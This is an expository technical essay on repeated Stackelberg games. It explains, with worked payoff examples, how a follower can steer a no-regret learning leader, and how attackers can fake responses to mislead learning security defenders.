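Under any rule, action $a$ brings the leader at least $\min_b \mu_l(a,b)$. If a pair fails the check when the follower answers all other actions with the worst responses, it must therefore fail under every other rule too. A single check settles whether a pair can be a target at all, and the condition is

$$\mu_l(a',b')>\max_{a\neq a'}\ \min_b\ \mu_l(a,b).$$

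The right-hand side is the most the leader can guarantee itself without playing $a'$. Since FBM goes through the pairs in order of the follower's reward, the first pair that passes is the best one for the follower. The search always ends because the equilibrium pair passes. If the follower answers the leader's other actions with the responses worst for the leader instead of its own best responses, those actions cannot earn the leader more.

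The condition uses only the leader's rewards. The follower's own rewards affect the order in which it tries the pairs, but not which pairs it can reach. The leader still gets at least its maximin value without randomisation, which is 0.4 in the three-by-three game. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (2022) proves that leaders that commit to randomised strategies in sequential games also get at least their maximin value.

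FBM takes little computation because a game with ten actions and ten responses has only 100 pairs to check. In longer games, where the players take several turns, the same kind of problem can be much harder. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) gives a fast algorithm for finding the best deterministic plan to commit to when players take turns and nothing happens by chance. With chance events, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases, but the paper also gives a way to get arbitrarily close to the best plan in reasonable time.

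### How much the follower gains

Write $(a_{fm},b_{fm})$ for the target that FBM finds. Yu and Chen's Proposition 2 states that if the equilibrium is unique, the follower's gain

$$\text{Gap}=\mu_f(a_{fm},b_{fm})-\mu_f(a_{se},b_{se})$$

is never negative, and is zero only if the two pairs are the same. The first part holds because the equilibrium pair is always among the candidates. The second also needs their assumption that the best target is unique, since otherwise two different pairs could give the follower the same reward.

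The follower gains nothing from manipulation in a zero-sum game. Its best response to each action is the worst one for the leader, so the equilibrium gives the leader its maximin value. Any pair that the follower would prefer gives the leader less, and so fails the check. The follower also gains nothing if the players share the same reward, because the equilibrium is then its favourite pair. Manipulation can help only in games between these extremes, where the follower prefers a pair that the leader would accept if its alternatives were worse.

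Even when the leader and follower share a reward, FBM differs from best-responding because the follower gives the worst response to the leader's non-target actions. Suppose there is one such action, which earns 0.1 less than the target if the follower best-responds and 0.5 less if the follower gives the worst response. Switching to the worst response reduces the main term of the UCB bound on regret, $8\ln T/\Delta$, from $80\ln T$ to $16\ln T$. Each trial of the action loses five times as much reward, but the leader needs only about a twenty-fifth as many trials. Zhao and colleagues left open how a far-sighted expert should treat a partner that is still learning. This calculation suggests that, in a finite game with a UCB leader, the expert should sometimes let the leader's poor choices earn little instead of best-responding to them.

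Proposition 3 concerns what the follower actually earns along the way. Let a leader with a given no-regret algorithm play $a_t$ against the FBM rule $F_{opt}$, and $\bar a_t$ against best responses. Then

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_f(a_t,F_{opt}(a_t))=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_f(\bar a_t,F_{br}(\bar a_t))+\text{Gap}+\delta(T),$$

where $\delta(T)$ goes to zero as the game gets longer. In the long run, then, the follower collects the full gain in every round on average.

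The leader's regret guarantee limits how long this takes. Let $\Delta_3$ be how much more the leader earns at the target than from its next-best action under the rule. The leader loses at least $\Delta_3$ in every round away from the target, so there are at most $R_{ext}(T)/\Delta_3$ such rounds. In the two-by-two game, $\Delta_3$ is 0.1, and the EXP3 bound over 100,000 rounds is about 980. The leader therefore spends at most about 9,800 rounds away from the target in expectation, and the follower earns at least 0.91 a round, compared with 0.1 in equilibrium. A lower regret bound for the leader would raise the follower's guaranteed minimum above 0.91.

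The worst responses make $\Delta_3$ as large as possible for a given target, so they also lead to the fastest learning. But they may lower the follower's own reward, and FBM ignores this loss because it disappears from the long-run average. In a short game, a follower may do better with a milder punishment that lowers its own reward less.

### Ties

The strict inequality in the follower's problem matters because a leader that earns the same from two actions has no reason to settle on the one the follower wants. Suppose $(a_1,b_2)$ in the two-by-two game gives the leader 0.2 instead of 0.1. If the follower answers $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, both actions earn the leader 0.2. The leader has no regret whichever it plays, but the follower earns either 1 or 0.05, depending on the leader's action.

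Work on commitment usually assumes that ties go in favour of the player who commits. In an appendix, Yu and Chen argue for the opposite assumption here, since a no-regret algorithm may drift between tied actions. Their pessimistic version of the algorithm still answers all other actions with the worst responses, but it accepts a target that ties for the leader's best action. It values each rule at the lowest follower reward among the tied actions and keeps the rule with the highest value so far. It stops when the next pair on the list could not beat that value even if the leader always played it.

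In the changed game, the rule aimed at $(a_2,b_1)$ has a value of 0.05, and the best the follower can secure is 0.1, the same as in equilibrium. Changing one of the leader's rewards by 0.1 has removed the whole gain. The follower can recover most of that gain by answering $a_2$ with $b_2$ with probability 0.1. This raises the leader's average reward for playing $a_2$ to 0.21, which breaks the tie, and still leaves the follower with 0.91.

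### The second mover commits first

The follower fixes its rule at the start and the leader adapts to it, so the follower in effect commits first. Hartline therefore calls the player with the static strategy the Stackelberg leader and the learning algorithm the follower.

How quickly each side adapts can decide who leads in this sense. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) studies an institution that classifies people who change their behaviour in response. Ordinary learning leads to a Stackelberg equilibrium with either side as the leader, depending on how often each side updates. In some cases it examines, both sides do better when the people lead. In Yu and Chen's game, only the follower gains from the reversal, and it is the slowest possible player because it never updates its rule.

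The follower benefits from committing to a rule rather than a single response. In the two-by-two game, if it always played $b_1$, the leader would choose $a_1$, and if it always played $b_2$, the leader would choose $a_2$. The follower would earn 0.1 either way. By making its response depend on the leader's action, it earns 1.

Engineers and economists study this kind of commitment as reverse, or inverse, Stackelberg games. One player announces a function from the other's decisions to its own, and the other then decides. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*, mention road tolls and electricity prices as applications, and note that the ordinary Stackelberg game is the special case in which the function is constant.

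In their worked example, each player wants to minimize a cost. The announcing player chooses a number $x$ and the other player a number $y$, and their costs are $(y-5)^2+x^2$ and $x^2+y^2-xy$, respectively. If the announcing player can only name a number, the other player replies with $y=x/2$. The best number to name is 2, which leads to $y=1$ and a cost of 20 for the announcing player. If the announcing player instead declares that it will set $x=2y-10$, the other player's cost becomes $3y^2-30y+100$, which is lowest at $y=5$. This makes $x$ zero, so the announcing player's cost falls from 20 to 0, while the other player's rises from 3 to 25.

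Averboukh (2014), in *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers*, proves a general result with the same construction as FBM. The announcing player picks a target pair of actions and promises to answer any deviation with the response that is worst for the other player. It can reach exactly those pairs that give the other player at least its maximin value. The condition is the same as Yu and Chen's, except that Averboukh allows ties and resolves them in favour of the announcing player. The result assumes that the other player knows the announced response function from the start, whereas a learning leader has to discover it from its own rewards.

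In contract theory, as Groot and colleagues note, the other party can usually refuse to take part if the offer is bad enough. This option would also help a learning leader. Suppose the leader in the two-by-two game has a third action, sitting out, that gives it 0.25 whatever the follower does. The target $(a_2,b_1)$ then fails because it gives the leader only 0.2. The two pairs that still pass, $(a_1,b_1)$ and $(a_2,b_2)$, both give the leader 0.3 and the follower 0.1. The leader regains its equilibrium reward without knowing anything about the follower's preferences, and it sits out only in trials.

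### Threats against a learner

Bošanský and colleagues observe that a player who commits to responses to future events needs some way to make its threats credible. In a single round the follower has none, like the monopolist in the chain-store game. But a bandit algorithm learns from the low rewards that the punishments cause, whether or not the threats are credible, so the follower doesn't need to announce its plan or have anyone enforce it.

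Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, were interested in similar threats because of US spectrum auctions, where the law treats open communication between bidders as collusion. Slides from AT&T Labs-Research, where both worked, describe two strategies against a learning opponent. "Bully" plays one fixed action and lets the opponent adapt to it. "Godfather" picks a pair of actions that is good for both players and plays its own part. If the opponent does not play the other part, Godfather punishes it by holding it to its maximin value.

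In one of the games on the slides, Bully earns 2. Godfather aims for a pair that gives it 6 and the opponent 3, which works because the opponent can guarantee itself only about 2.7 by randomising. Another pair would give the threatening player 9, but it leaves the opponent with 2, less than it can guarantee itself, so no threat could keep the opponent there. FBM discards pairs for the same reason. The main difference is that the players in those games move simultaneously, so Godfather has to remember that the opponent deviated and punish it afterwards. A follower that sees the leader's action first can punish in the same round and needs no memory.

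According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can use threats to sustain almost any feasible outcome in which each player gets more than the others can force it down to. The usual versions require each player's strategy to be a best reply to the other's. When FBM plays against a no-regret algorithm, only the leader's strategy meets this requirement. The leader cannot gain in the long run by changing its algorithm while the follower's rule stays fixed, but the follower may be able to gain by switching to a rule outside the class that FBM searches.

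### Random responses can do better

FBM finds the best rule among those that always give the same response to the same action. The following game, which is not from Yu and Chen's paper, shows how much a follower can lose from this restriction.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.1 |
| $a_2$ | 0.2, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.2 |

The follower's best response is always $b_1$, so the equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$, with 0.5 for the leader and 0.3 for the follower. The follower would earn more at $(a_2,b_1)$, but this pair gives the leader only 0.2, while $a_1$ gives it at least 0.3 whatever the follower plays. FBM therefore discards the pair and accepts $(a_1,b_1)$. No deterministic rule earns the follower more than 0.3.

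Now let the follower answer $a_1$ with $b_2$, and answer $a_2$ with $b_1$ 70 per cent of the time and $b_2$ otherwise, drawing afresh in each round. The leader's average reward from $a_2$ is

$$0.7\times 0.2+0.3\times 0.6=0.32,$$

which is more than the 0.3 it gets from $a_1$. The leader settles on $a_2$, and the follower earns

$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times 0.2=0.76.$$

The follower gets two and a half times its equilibrium reward in a game where FBM would gain it nothing. It does this by playing $b_2$ just often enough to keep the leader from switching actions.

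The leader's guarantee still holds despite the randomness, because each action has a constant average reward. If all rewards are 1 or 0, the leader cannot detect the randomness from its own rewards. For example, if an action has a 20 per cent chance of a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 60 per cent chance with probability 0.3, its overall chance of a 1 is 32 per cent, and its rewards look the same as if that chance were fixed.

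The follower can consider each leader action $a'$ in turn as a target. It still answers the other actions with the responses that are worst for the leader, since randomising there would only make those actions more attractive. For $a'$, it chooses probabilities that maximise its own average reward while keeping the leader's average above the condition's right-hand side. This is a linear programme with one constraint besides requiring the probabilities to sum to one, so the follower never needs to mix more than two responses. There is usually no exact best mixture. In the example, the follower's reward approaches 0.80 as the share of $b_1$ approaches 75 per cent, but at 75 per cent the leader is indifferent between its two actions.

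A follower in a game of limited length should stay further from the tie. With a 70 per cent share of $b_1$, the leader's two actions differ by only 0.02 in average reward, so the leader takes a long time to learn which is better. The approximation used earlier for a UCB leader gives these average rewards for the follower.

| Share of $b_1$ after $a_2$ | Leader's reward from $a_2$ | Follower, 10,000 rounds | Follower, 100,000 rounds | Follower, 1,000,000 rounds |
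|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 70% | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

All of these are far above the 0.3 the follower earns in equilibrium. Of the three mixtures, the most aggressive is best only in the longest game and is worst in the shortest.

Being able to sit out also protects the leader less when the follower can randomise. In the two-by-two game with a safe option worth 0.25, the follower can answer $a_2$ with $b_1$ slightly less than half the time. The leader then earns slightly more than 0.25 from $a_2$, so it stays in the game, and the follower earns almost 0.55. That is well below the 1 it earned before, but more than five times its equilibrium reward.

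### One simulated game

Yu and Chen tested FBM on a single game with five actions and five responses. They drew each player's average reward for each action-response pair independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the reward in any round was either 0 or 1. The leader ran EXP3 with forced exploration in 1 per cent of rounds. They simulated the game five times for each kind of follower. Once play had settled, the follower that used FBM earned about 0.22 more per round than the one that best-responded.

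The five runs repeat the same game, so they show how much luck affects the course of play, but not how the gain varies from game to game. The figure of 0.22 follows from the average rewards and could be calculated without a simulation. The experiment does confirm that an EXP3 leader reaches the target within a practical number of rounds, whereas Proposition 3 predicts this only for the long run.

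By a rough calculation, the average gain in games drawn this way is half of what Yu and Chen found in their one game. The two players' rewards are independent, so the follower's equilibrium reward is the largest of five random numbers, which averages 5/6, or 0.83. On average about 17 of the 25 pairs pass the leader's check, and the largest of 17 random numbers averages about 0.94, so the follower gains about 0.11. The leader's average reward falls by more than that, from 0.83 to about 0.66.

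Manipulation gains the follower less in random games with more responses, because best-responding already earns it nearly the maximum. With 20 responses, the follower earns 0.95 on average by best-responding, so manipulation can add an average of at most 0.05. But the rewards in real conflicts are not independent random numbers, and the gain depends heavily on how the two players' interests are related. The gain is 0.9 in the first two-by-two game and zero in every zero-sum game.

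## A follower that must first learn the leader's rewards

So far the follower has known every average reward before play began. Few real followers know that much. A rival may see an established firm's profits each quarter, but profits vary for many reasons, so it would take many quarters to work out the average profit from each combination of moves. Yu and Chen therefore also study a follower that starts with no knowledge of either player's rewards and sees a noisy sample of both after each round. It has to look for the best manipulation while the leader is already learning from its responses.

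### Learning and manipulating at once

Their algorithm is called FMUCB, for "follower's manipulation by UCB". It takes the same steps as Follower's Best Manipulation, but uses estimates in place of the true averages. For each pair of an action $a$ and a response $b$, the follower records its own average reward $\hat\mu_f(a,b)$, the leader's average reward $\hat\mu_l(a,b)$, and a margin of error

$$m(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(ABT/\delta)}{n(a,b)}}.$$

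Here $n(a,b)$ is the number of times the pair $(a,b)$ has occurred, $A$ is the number of actions, $B$ is the number of responses, and $\delta$ is a small probability of failure that the follower accepts. In each round, the follower does the following.

1. It takes the pair $(a',b')$ with the highest optimistic estimate of its own reward, $\hat\mu_f+m$, as a candidate target.
2. For every other leader action, it picks the response with the lowest pessimistic estimate of the leader's reward, $\hat\mu_l-m$.
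3. It checks whether $\hat\mu_l(a',b')$ is higher than the pessimistic estimates for all the other actions under this rule. If so, it uses the rule. If not, it drops the pair for this round and returns to step 1.

The optimistic estimate makes the follower try pairs that might turn out to be good targets. The pessimistic estimate makes it try rarely used responses that might be harsher punishments than any it knows. In the check, low estimates for the other actions make the follower less likely to reject a good target by mistake. It can still do so after an unlucky run of rewards at the target, because the check uses the plain average there. But a pair with few trials also has a low pessimistic estimate, so the follower will tend to try it again as a punishment and correct the average.

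In the two-by-two game, the target is $(a_2,b_1)$. With 100,000 rounds and $\delta=0.01$, the margin of error after $n$ trials of a pair is about $\sqrt{35/n}$. The target gives the follower 1 and every other pair gives it at most 0.1, so another pair can look better only during its first 43 or so trials. Learning how to punish $a_1$ takes longer. The right punishment is $b_2$, which leaves the leader with 0.1 instead of the 0.3 it gets under $b_1$, but the follower must try $b_1$ many times before ruling it out. If the measured averages equal the true ones, the follower's mistakes add up roughly as follows.

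| Times the leader has played $a_1$ | Times the follower has answered with $b_1$ | Leader's average reward from $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 330 | 100 | 0.16 |
| 2,050 | 300 | 0.13 |
| 8,900 | 500 | 0.11 |

The mistakes make $a_1$ look better to the leader than it should, but its average reward stays below the 0.2 that $a_2$ gives, so the leader still settles on $a_2$.

### How often the follower gets it wrong

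Let $W$ be the number of rounds in which the follower's rule differs from the best manipulation. Yu and Chen bound $W$ in terms of $\varepsilon$, the smallest of three gaps:

- how much less the follower earns at the next-best pair than at the target;
- how much more the leader earns from the second-worst response to an action than from the worst;
- how far the pairs that the follower would like even better fall short in the leader's check.

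If any of these gaps is small, the follower needs many samples to tell two options apart.

Theorem 4 concerns a leader that runs EXP3 and picks an action at random with probability $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is of order $T^{-1/3}$. With probability at least $1-3\delta$,

$$W\le O\!\left(\frac{A^2B}{\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{ABT}{\delta}\,\ln\frac1\delta\right),$$

and the probability that the leader plays anything but the target action $a_{fm}$ in the last round is at most

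$$\alpha+A\exp\!\left(-\Delta_3T^{2/3}+2\sqrt{2A\ln\tfrac2\delta}\;T^{1/3}+\frac{C A^2B}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{ABT}{\delta}\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $\Delta_3$ is again the leader's advantage at the target over its next-best action. The term with $T^{2/3}$ eventually outweighs the others, so the probability shrinks towards $\alpha$, which goes to zero as the game gets longer.

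Theorem 5 concerns a leader that runs UCB with the enlarged bonus $\sqrt{S_0/n_a}$. The bound on the follower's errors is then smaller,

$$W\le O\!\left(\frac{AB}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{ABT}{\delta}\right),$$

and in games longer than order $AS_0/\Delta_3^2$, Yu and Chen put the probability of a wrong last action at no more than $\delta/T$.

The two bounds on $W$ differ by a factor of $A/\alpha$. The follower can learn about an action only when the leader plays it, and an EXP3 leader may play an action it doesn't favor only in its random rounds. Over a million rounds, $\alpha$ is on the order of 0.01, so with two actions the follower may wait about 200 rounds for each new sample. If it has the wrong rule while it waits, all of those rounds count towards $W$.

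Against either leader, $W$ grows much more slowly than $T$. A follower that must first learn the rewards therefore earns the same long-run average as an omniscient one, provided it can see the leader's rewards. How long this takes is less certain. In the two-by-two game, with $\delta=0.01$ and $C$ set to 1, the exponent in Theorem 4 becomes negative only after about a billion rounds. Before that, the theorem gives no useful limit on the leader's last action.

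Yu and Chen's simulation suggests that much shorter games are enough. They again simulated a five-by-five game, with five runs for each combination of players. Against both kinds of leader, FMUCB earned the follower about 0.3 more per round than learning its best responses with UCB. The omniscient follower's advantage was only 0.22, even though both followers end up at the same target in any one game. The difference must therefore come from the set-up rather than from any benefit of learning. For example, the comparison follower may still have been learning its best responses, or the average rewards may have been drawn differently.

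### Exploration the leader could not tune

Theorem 5 depends on a leader that explores far more than usual, with

$$S_0=O\!\left(\frac{B}{\varepsilon^3}\ln\frac{ABT}{\delta}\right).$$

The leader would need to know $\varepsilon$ to set this number, and $\varepsilon$ depends on the follower's rewards and on which pairs the follower most wants to reach. A leader that sees only its own rewards knows neither. It could guess a low value of $\varepsilon$ to be safe, but halving the guess multiplies $S_0$ by eight.

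Such a leader also learns very slowly. In the two-by-two game, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and over 100,000 rounds $S_0$ is about 35,000 if the hidden constant is 1. By the approximation used earlier for UCB, the leader would play $a_1$ in about 44 per cent of the rounds, compared with 2 per cent under the standard formula. An omniscient follower would earn about 0.58 per round instead of 0.98. The proof relies on the large bonus, but a leader with the ordinary bonus would be easier to steer in this game.

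The EXP3 leader in Theorem 4 needs no such knowledge, because its settings depend only on the length of the game.

### A follower that sees only its own rewards

Yu and Chen hold that a follower that sees only its own rewards cannot steer the leader and should best-respond. If the follower learns its best responses with UCB, its loss from not best-responding is at most of order $AB\ln(T/\delta)/\Delta_1$, where $\Delta_1$ is the smallest reward gap between its best and second-best responses to any leader action. Theorems 2 and 3 show that play settles on the Stackelberg equilibrium if the leader runs EXP3 with forced exploration or UCB with the enlarged bonus. The bounds have the same form as those in Theorems 4 and 5.

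They prove convergence but only assert that best-responding is the follower's best strategy. Their reason is that the follower doesn't know the leader's rewards. But the follower sees the leader's actions and can compare its own rewards over long stretches of play.

Suppose the follower in the two-by-two game best-responds for 10,000 rounds against a UCB leader. The leader mostly plays $a_1$, and the follower earns about 0.18 a round. As an experiment, the follower then answers $a_1$ with $b_2$ for the next 100,000 rounds. The leader's estimates from the earlier rounds still favour $a_1$, so it takes over 20,000 rounds to switch actions, but the follower still averages about 0.88 a round over those 100,000 rounds. It has found the best manipulation without seeing any of the leader's rewards.

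This kind of search works only in very small games. Each test has to be much longer than all the play before it, because the leader's averages include every earlier reward. A follower can manage this for four rules, but not for the 3,125 rules of a five-by-five game. A follower that sees the leader's rewards can work out which rules are worth using instead of testing them one by one.

### Learning from the leader's commitments

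A follower can search much faster if the leader's choices reveal more. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) studies a follower that starts out knowing nothing about the leader's payoffs. The leader knows its own payoffs but not the follower's. The follower reports made-up preferences, and the leader commits to the probability distribution over its actions that would be best against a follower with those preferences. The follower then reports different preferences and sees how the commitment changes. The paper proves that the follower can find its best false report with a number of such queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

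The two-by-two game shows how such queries work. Let $p$ be the probability that the leader plays $a_1$. The follower now sees $p$ but not the action drawn, so it gives one response to the whole mixture. The leader's average reward is $0.2+0.1p$ if the follower plays $b_1$, and $0.3-0.2p$ if it plays $b_2$.

Suppose the follower claims to prefer $b_1$ when $p$ is below some threshold $q$, and $b_2$ when $p$ is above it. The leader does best to choose $p=q$, where the follower is supposedly indifferent. At that point, the leader prefers $b_2$ if $q$ is less than one third and $b_1$ if $q$ is more than one third. The follower can therefore start with $q$ at one half, then raise it whenever the leader prefers $b_2$ and lower it whenever the leader prefers $b_1$. Ten queries bring $q$ within a thousandth of one third.

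The follower wants $b_1$ with $p$ as low as possible, so one third is also its best threshold. It then gets $0.1/3+2/3=0.7$ a round instead of the 0.1 it would get by being honest. The leader's reward falls from 0.3 to about 0.233, which is the leader's maximin value when it may randomise.

In larger games, the follower uses similar queries to learn the direction in which the leader's payoff rises for each response. It then looks for pairs of outcomes that the leader values equally, to put the payoffs for different responses on a common scale. The follower can then tell which outcomes give the leader at least its maximin value, though it never learns the payoffs themselves. Birmpas and colleagues had already proved that these are exactly the outcomes a false report can bring about.

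Three differences in setting explain why Chen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Yu and Chen. In Chen and colleagues' setting, the leader already knows its own payoffs, so each commitment reveals its preferences exactly. A bandit leader has to learn its preferences from noisy rewards, which may take thousands of rounds. Chen and colleagues' leader also believes that each report comes from a new follower, as an online platform might if one user opened many accounts. It therefore starts afresh each time, while a bandit leader carries its old averages into every new test. Finally, Chen and colleagues count queries but not the reward the follower gives up while making them, whereas the reward of Yu and Chen's follower counts in every round.

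The queries are also unusually informative, because the follower can name an outcome and learn whether it is one of the leader's best options, even when several are tied. In the example, the leader chooses $p=q$ on both sides of one third, so the commitment alone would not reveal which response the leader wanted. A leader that shifted $p$ slightly to break the tie would reveal this. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the follower can still succeed if it sees only the one equilibrium the leader picks.

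A learner can also hide its payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies simultaneous-move games in which one player tries to steer a no-regret learner without knowing the learner's payoffs. The paper constructs two games that differ only in those payoffs. For any strategy the steering player uses, some no-regret algorithm for the learner keeps the steering player well below its Stackelberg value in one of the two games. A no-regret learner can make a limited number of mistakes, and it can use them to hide its payoffs.

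Steering becomes possible again if the learner follows a more predictable rule. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a learner with two actions that always shifts towards the one that would have done better against the steering player's last move. Each shift reveals which action was better for the learner, so the steering player can find the point where the learner is indifferent by repeatedly halving the search range, much as in the example above. UCB and EXP3 are not designed to hide anything either, which is why the long test against a UCB leader succeeds.

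### A leader led astray by accident

A leader can also settle on the wrong action when the follower is only trying to learn its own best responses. Yu and Chen's Theorem 1, on the leader's regret when both players run UCB, is based on the following game.

| Leader's action | Follower's response | Leader's reward | Follower's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $b_1$ | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| $a_1$ | $b_2$ | 0.9 | 0.2 |
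| $a_2$ | $b_1$ | 1 | 0.8 |
| $a_2$ | $b_2$ | 0 | 0.79 |

The equilibrium is $(a_2,b_1)$, which is also the best outcome for both players. But after $a_2$, the follower's two responses differ by only 0.01 in its own reward, so it tries them about equally often for a long time. The leader gets 1 from one response and 0 from the other, so it earns about 0.5 from $a_2$ while the follower is learning. It earns at least 0.9 from $a_1$, so it turns to $a_1$, and the follower then gets few chances to learn what to do after $a_2$.

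Yu and Chen simplify the proof by letting both players observe their true average rewards. They show that the number of times the leader plays $a_2$ grows only in proportion to $\ln T$, so the leader's Stackelberg regret grows in proportion to $T$. With 100,000 rounds and $\delta=0.01$, the leader tries $a_2$ only about 150 times by a rough calculation. The leader then loses about 0.05 a round compared with the equilibrium, and the follower loses about 0.5.

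The enlarged bonus in Theorem 3 solves this problem in principle. But $\varepsilon$, here the smaller of the two players' gaps, is only 0.01 in this game, so with hidden constants set to 1, the guarantee applies only to games of more than a trillion rounds.

The same thing can happen to learners that simply explore for a while and then commit. Donahue and colleagues give this example.

| Leader's action | Follower's response | Leader's reward | Follower's reward |
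|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $b_1$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $a_1$ | $b_2$ | 0.2 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | $b_1$ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| $a_2$ | $b_2$ | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each player tries its options in turn, then keeps the one with the highest measured average. The follower does this separately for each leader action. If the leader finishes exploring first, the follower has played $b_1$ and $b_2$ equally often, so the leader's expected averages are 0.4 for $a_1$ and 0.45 for $a_2$. The leader will probably commit to $a_2$, even though $a_1$ would earn it 0.6 once the follower learned to play $b_1$. If it does, both players lose at least 0.1 in every remaining round.

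Noise sometimes leads the leader to the right choice, but Donahue and colleagues show that the leader chooses wrongly at least a quarter of the time, however long it explores. More exploration makes a wrong choice more likely as long as the follower is still exploring too. With the noise they assume, the chance of a wrong choice is about 64 per cent after 100 trials of each action, 87 per cent after 1,000, and almost 100 per cent after 10,000.

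Their remedy is for the leader to try all its actions until the follower has settled, discard the rewards from that period, and only then start measuring its rewards. In this game it would measure 0.6 and 0.5 and choose correctly. In general, both players' regret is then at most of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, against a benchmark that allows for small errors by the other player. In Yu and Chen's game, the leader's benchmark is 0.96 a round instead of 1, because a follower that is wrong by 0.01 might play $b_2$ after $a_2$.

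If the two players broadly agree on which outcomes differ by a lot, the leader doesn't need to wait. Donahue and colleagues prove that regret of order $\sqrt T$, again up to logarithmic factors, is possible even when measured against the equilibrium. The bound grows with the largest ratio between one player's difference in reward and the other's. That ratio is 100 in Yu and Chen's game, where a difference of 0.01 for the follower corresponds to a difference of 1 for the leader.

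The leader benefits from discarding early rewards when the follower's responses improve as it learns, but not when the follower manipulates on purpose. In the first two-by-two game, the leader would discard its records, start again, and measure the same 0.1 and 0.2 as before.

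## A security defender that learns from faked responses

Most of the leaders discussed so far run bandit algorithms, but research on manipulated leaders began with leaders that know their own payoffs and try to learn what the follower prefers. Such a leader commits to a series of probability distributions over its actions, observes the follower's response to each, and then chooses the distribution that would be best for it if every response were honest. The main papers on deceiving this kind of leader, several of them about security, appeared in 2019 and 2020, years before Yu and Chen's.

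In a security game, the leader is a defender with a few guards and a larger number of targets, and the follower is an attacker who picks one target. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) lists Los Angeles Airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service among the users of schedules based on such games. The defender randomises where the guards go, so an attacker who watches for long enough can learn how often a guard covers each target, but not where the guards will be on a given day.

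Let $c_i$ be the probability that a guard covers target $i$. The defender gets $r_i$ if it stops an attack there and a lower payoff $p_i$ if the attack succeeds, so it expects

$$u_d(c,i)=c_i\,r_i+(1-c_i)\,p_i.$$

The attacker's expected payoff has the same form, with its own values, but it falls as coverage of the attacked target rises. Once the attacker has chosen a target, coverage of the other targets affects neither player's payoff.

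### How the defender learns

The defender, as leader, has to learn which response each commitment draws from the follower. For each possible response, the commitments to which it is the follower's best reply form a region with straight edges, because the follower's expected payoff is linear in the leader's probabilities. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method for finding these regions. The leader takes two commitments that drew different responses, tries the one halfway between them, and keeps halving the distance until it finds a point on an edge. More searches around that point reveal the rest of the edge. Once the leader has found all the regions, it works out its best commitment within each and picks the best of these.

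This learner is judged by how many queries it makes, whereas a bandit learner is judged by how much reward it loses. According to Bacchiocchi and colleagues, the first such algorithm, from 2009, could need a number of queries that grew exponentially with the number of leader actions and the precision of the payoffs. A 2019 algorithm removed the exponential dependence on precision. Its designers also proved that every method needs a number of queries exponential in either the number of leader actions or the number of responses. Bacchiocchi and colleagues remove several restrictive assumptions from that algorithm, including the assumption that the follower breaks ties in whatever way the algorithm needs. They still assume that every response is a true best response.

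### One guard and two targets

Gan, Guo and colleagues begin with a defender that has one guard to protect two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds and nothing if it fails. A successful attack earns the attacker 3 at A and 1 at B, and a failed attack earns nothing.

If the guard covers A with probability $c_A$ and B the rest of the time, the attacker expects $3(1-c_A)$ from attacking A and $c_A$ from attacking B, so it prefers A while $c_A$ is below 3/4. The defender wants to cover A as much as possible without driving the attacker to B, where the guard would seldom be, so it chooses coverage (3/4, 1/4). The attacker is then indifferent and, by the usual convention, breaks the tie in the defender's favour by attacking A. The defender's expected payoff is −1/4 and the attacker's is 3/4.

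Now suppose the attacker behaves as though A were worth only 1 to it. The defender finds the edge at 1/2 instead of 3/4 and splits its guard evenly. The attacker then hits A, which fits its pretence because an attacker that valued A at 1 would be indifferent between the targets. The attacker's payoff doubles to 3/2 and the defender's falls to −1/2.

Other lies do worse, as the following table shows. In every row the attacker is truthful about B.

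| Value the attacker claims for A | Coverage of A and B | Target attacked | Defender's payoff | Attacker's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the truth) | 3/4, 1/4 | A | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | A | −1/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | A | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 | B | −1/3 | 1/3 |

The less the attacker claims to care about A, the less the defender guards it, but only down to an even split. Below that, the defender would rather face an attack on B, so it chooses a coverage at which the imitated attacker is willing to attack B. The real attacker would then have to attack B too to keep up the pretence.

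### Why the best lie leads to the maximin strategy

An even split is also the defender's maximin strategy, the randomised coverage with the best guaranteed payoff whatever the attacker does. It guarantees at least −1/2, and any other split leaves one target with less protection. Gan and colleagues prove (Theorem 3) that in every security game of this kind, at least one of the attacker's best lies leads the defender to its maximin strategy. The defender could have computed that strategy from its own payoffs without making any queries.

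The proof uses the fact that each player's payoff depends only on the coverage of the attacked target. Suppose the defender plays its maximin coverage and puts no more protection on any target than its guaranteed payoff $\bar u$ requires. An attack on any target with some protection then gives the defender exactly $\bar u$. The attacker chooses the target with the highest true payoff for itself. To earn more with another lie, it would have to attack a target that had less protection than under the maximin coverage. The defender would then get less than $\bar u$, so it would not have settled on that coverage when maximin guarantees $\bar u$.

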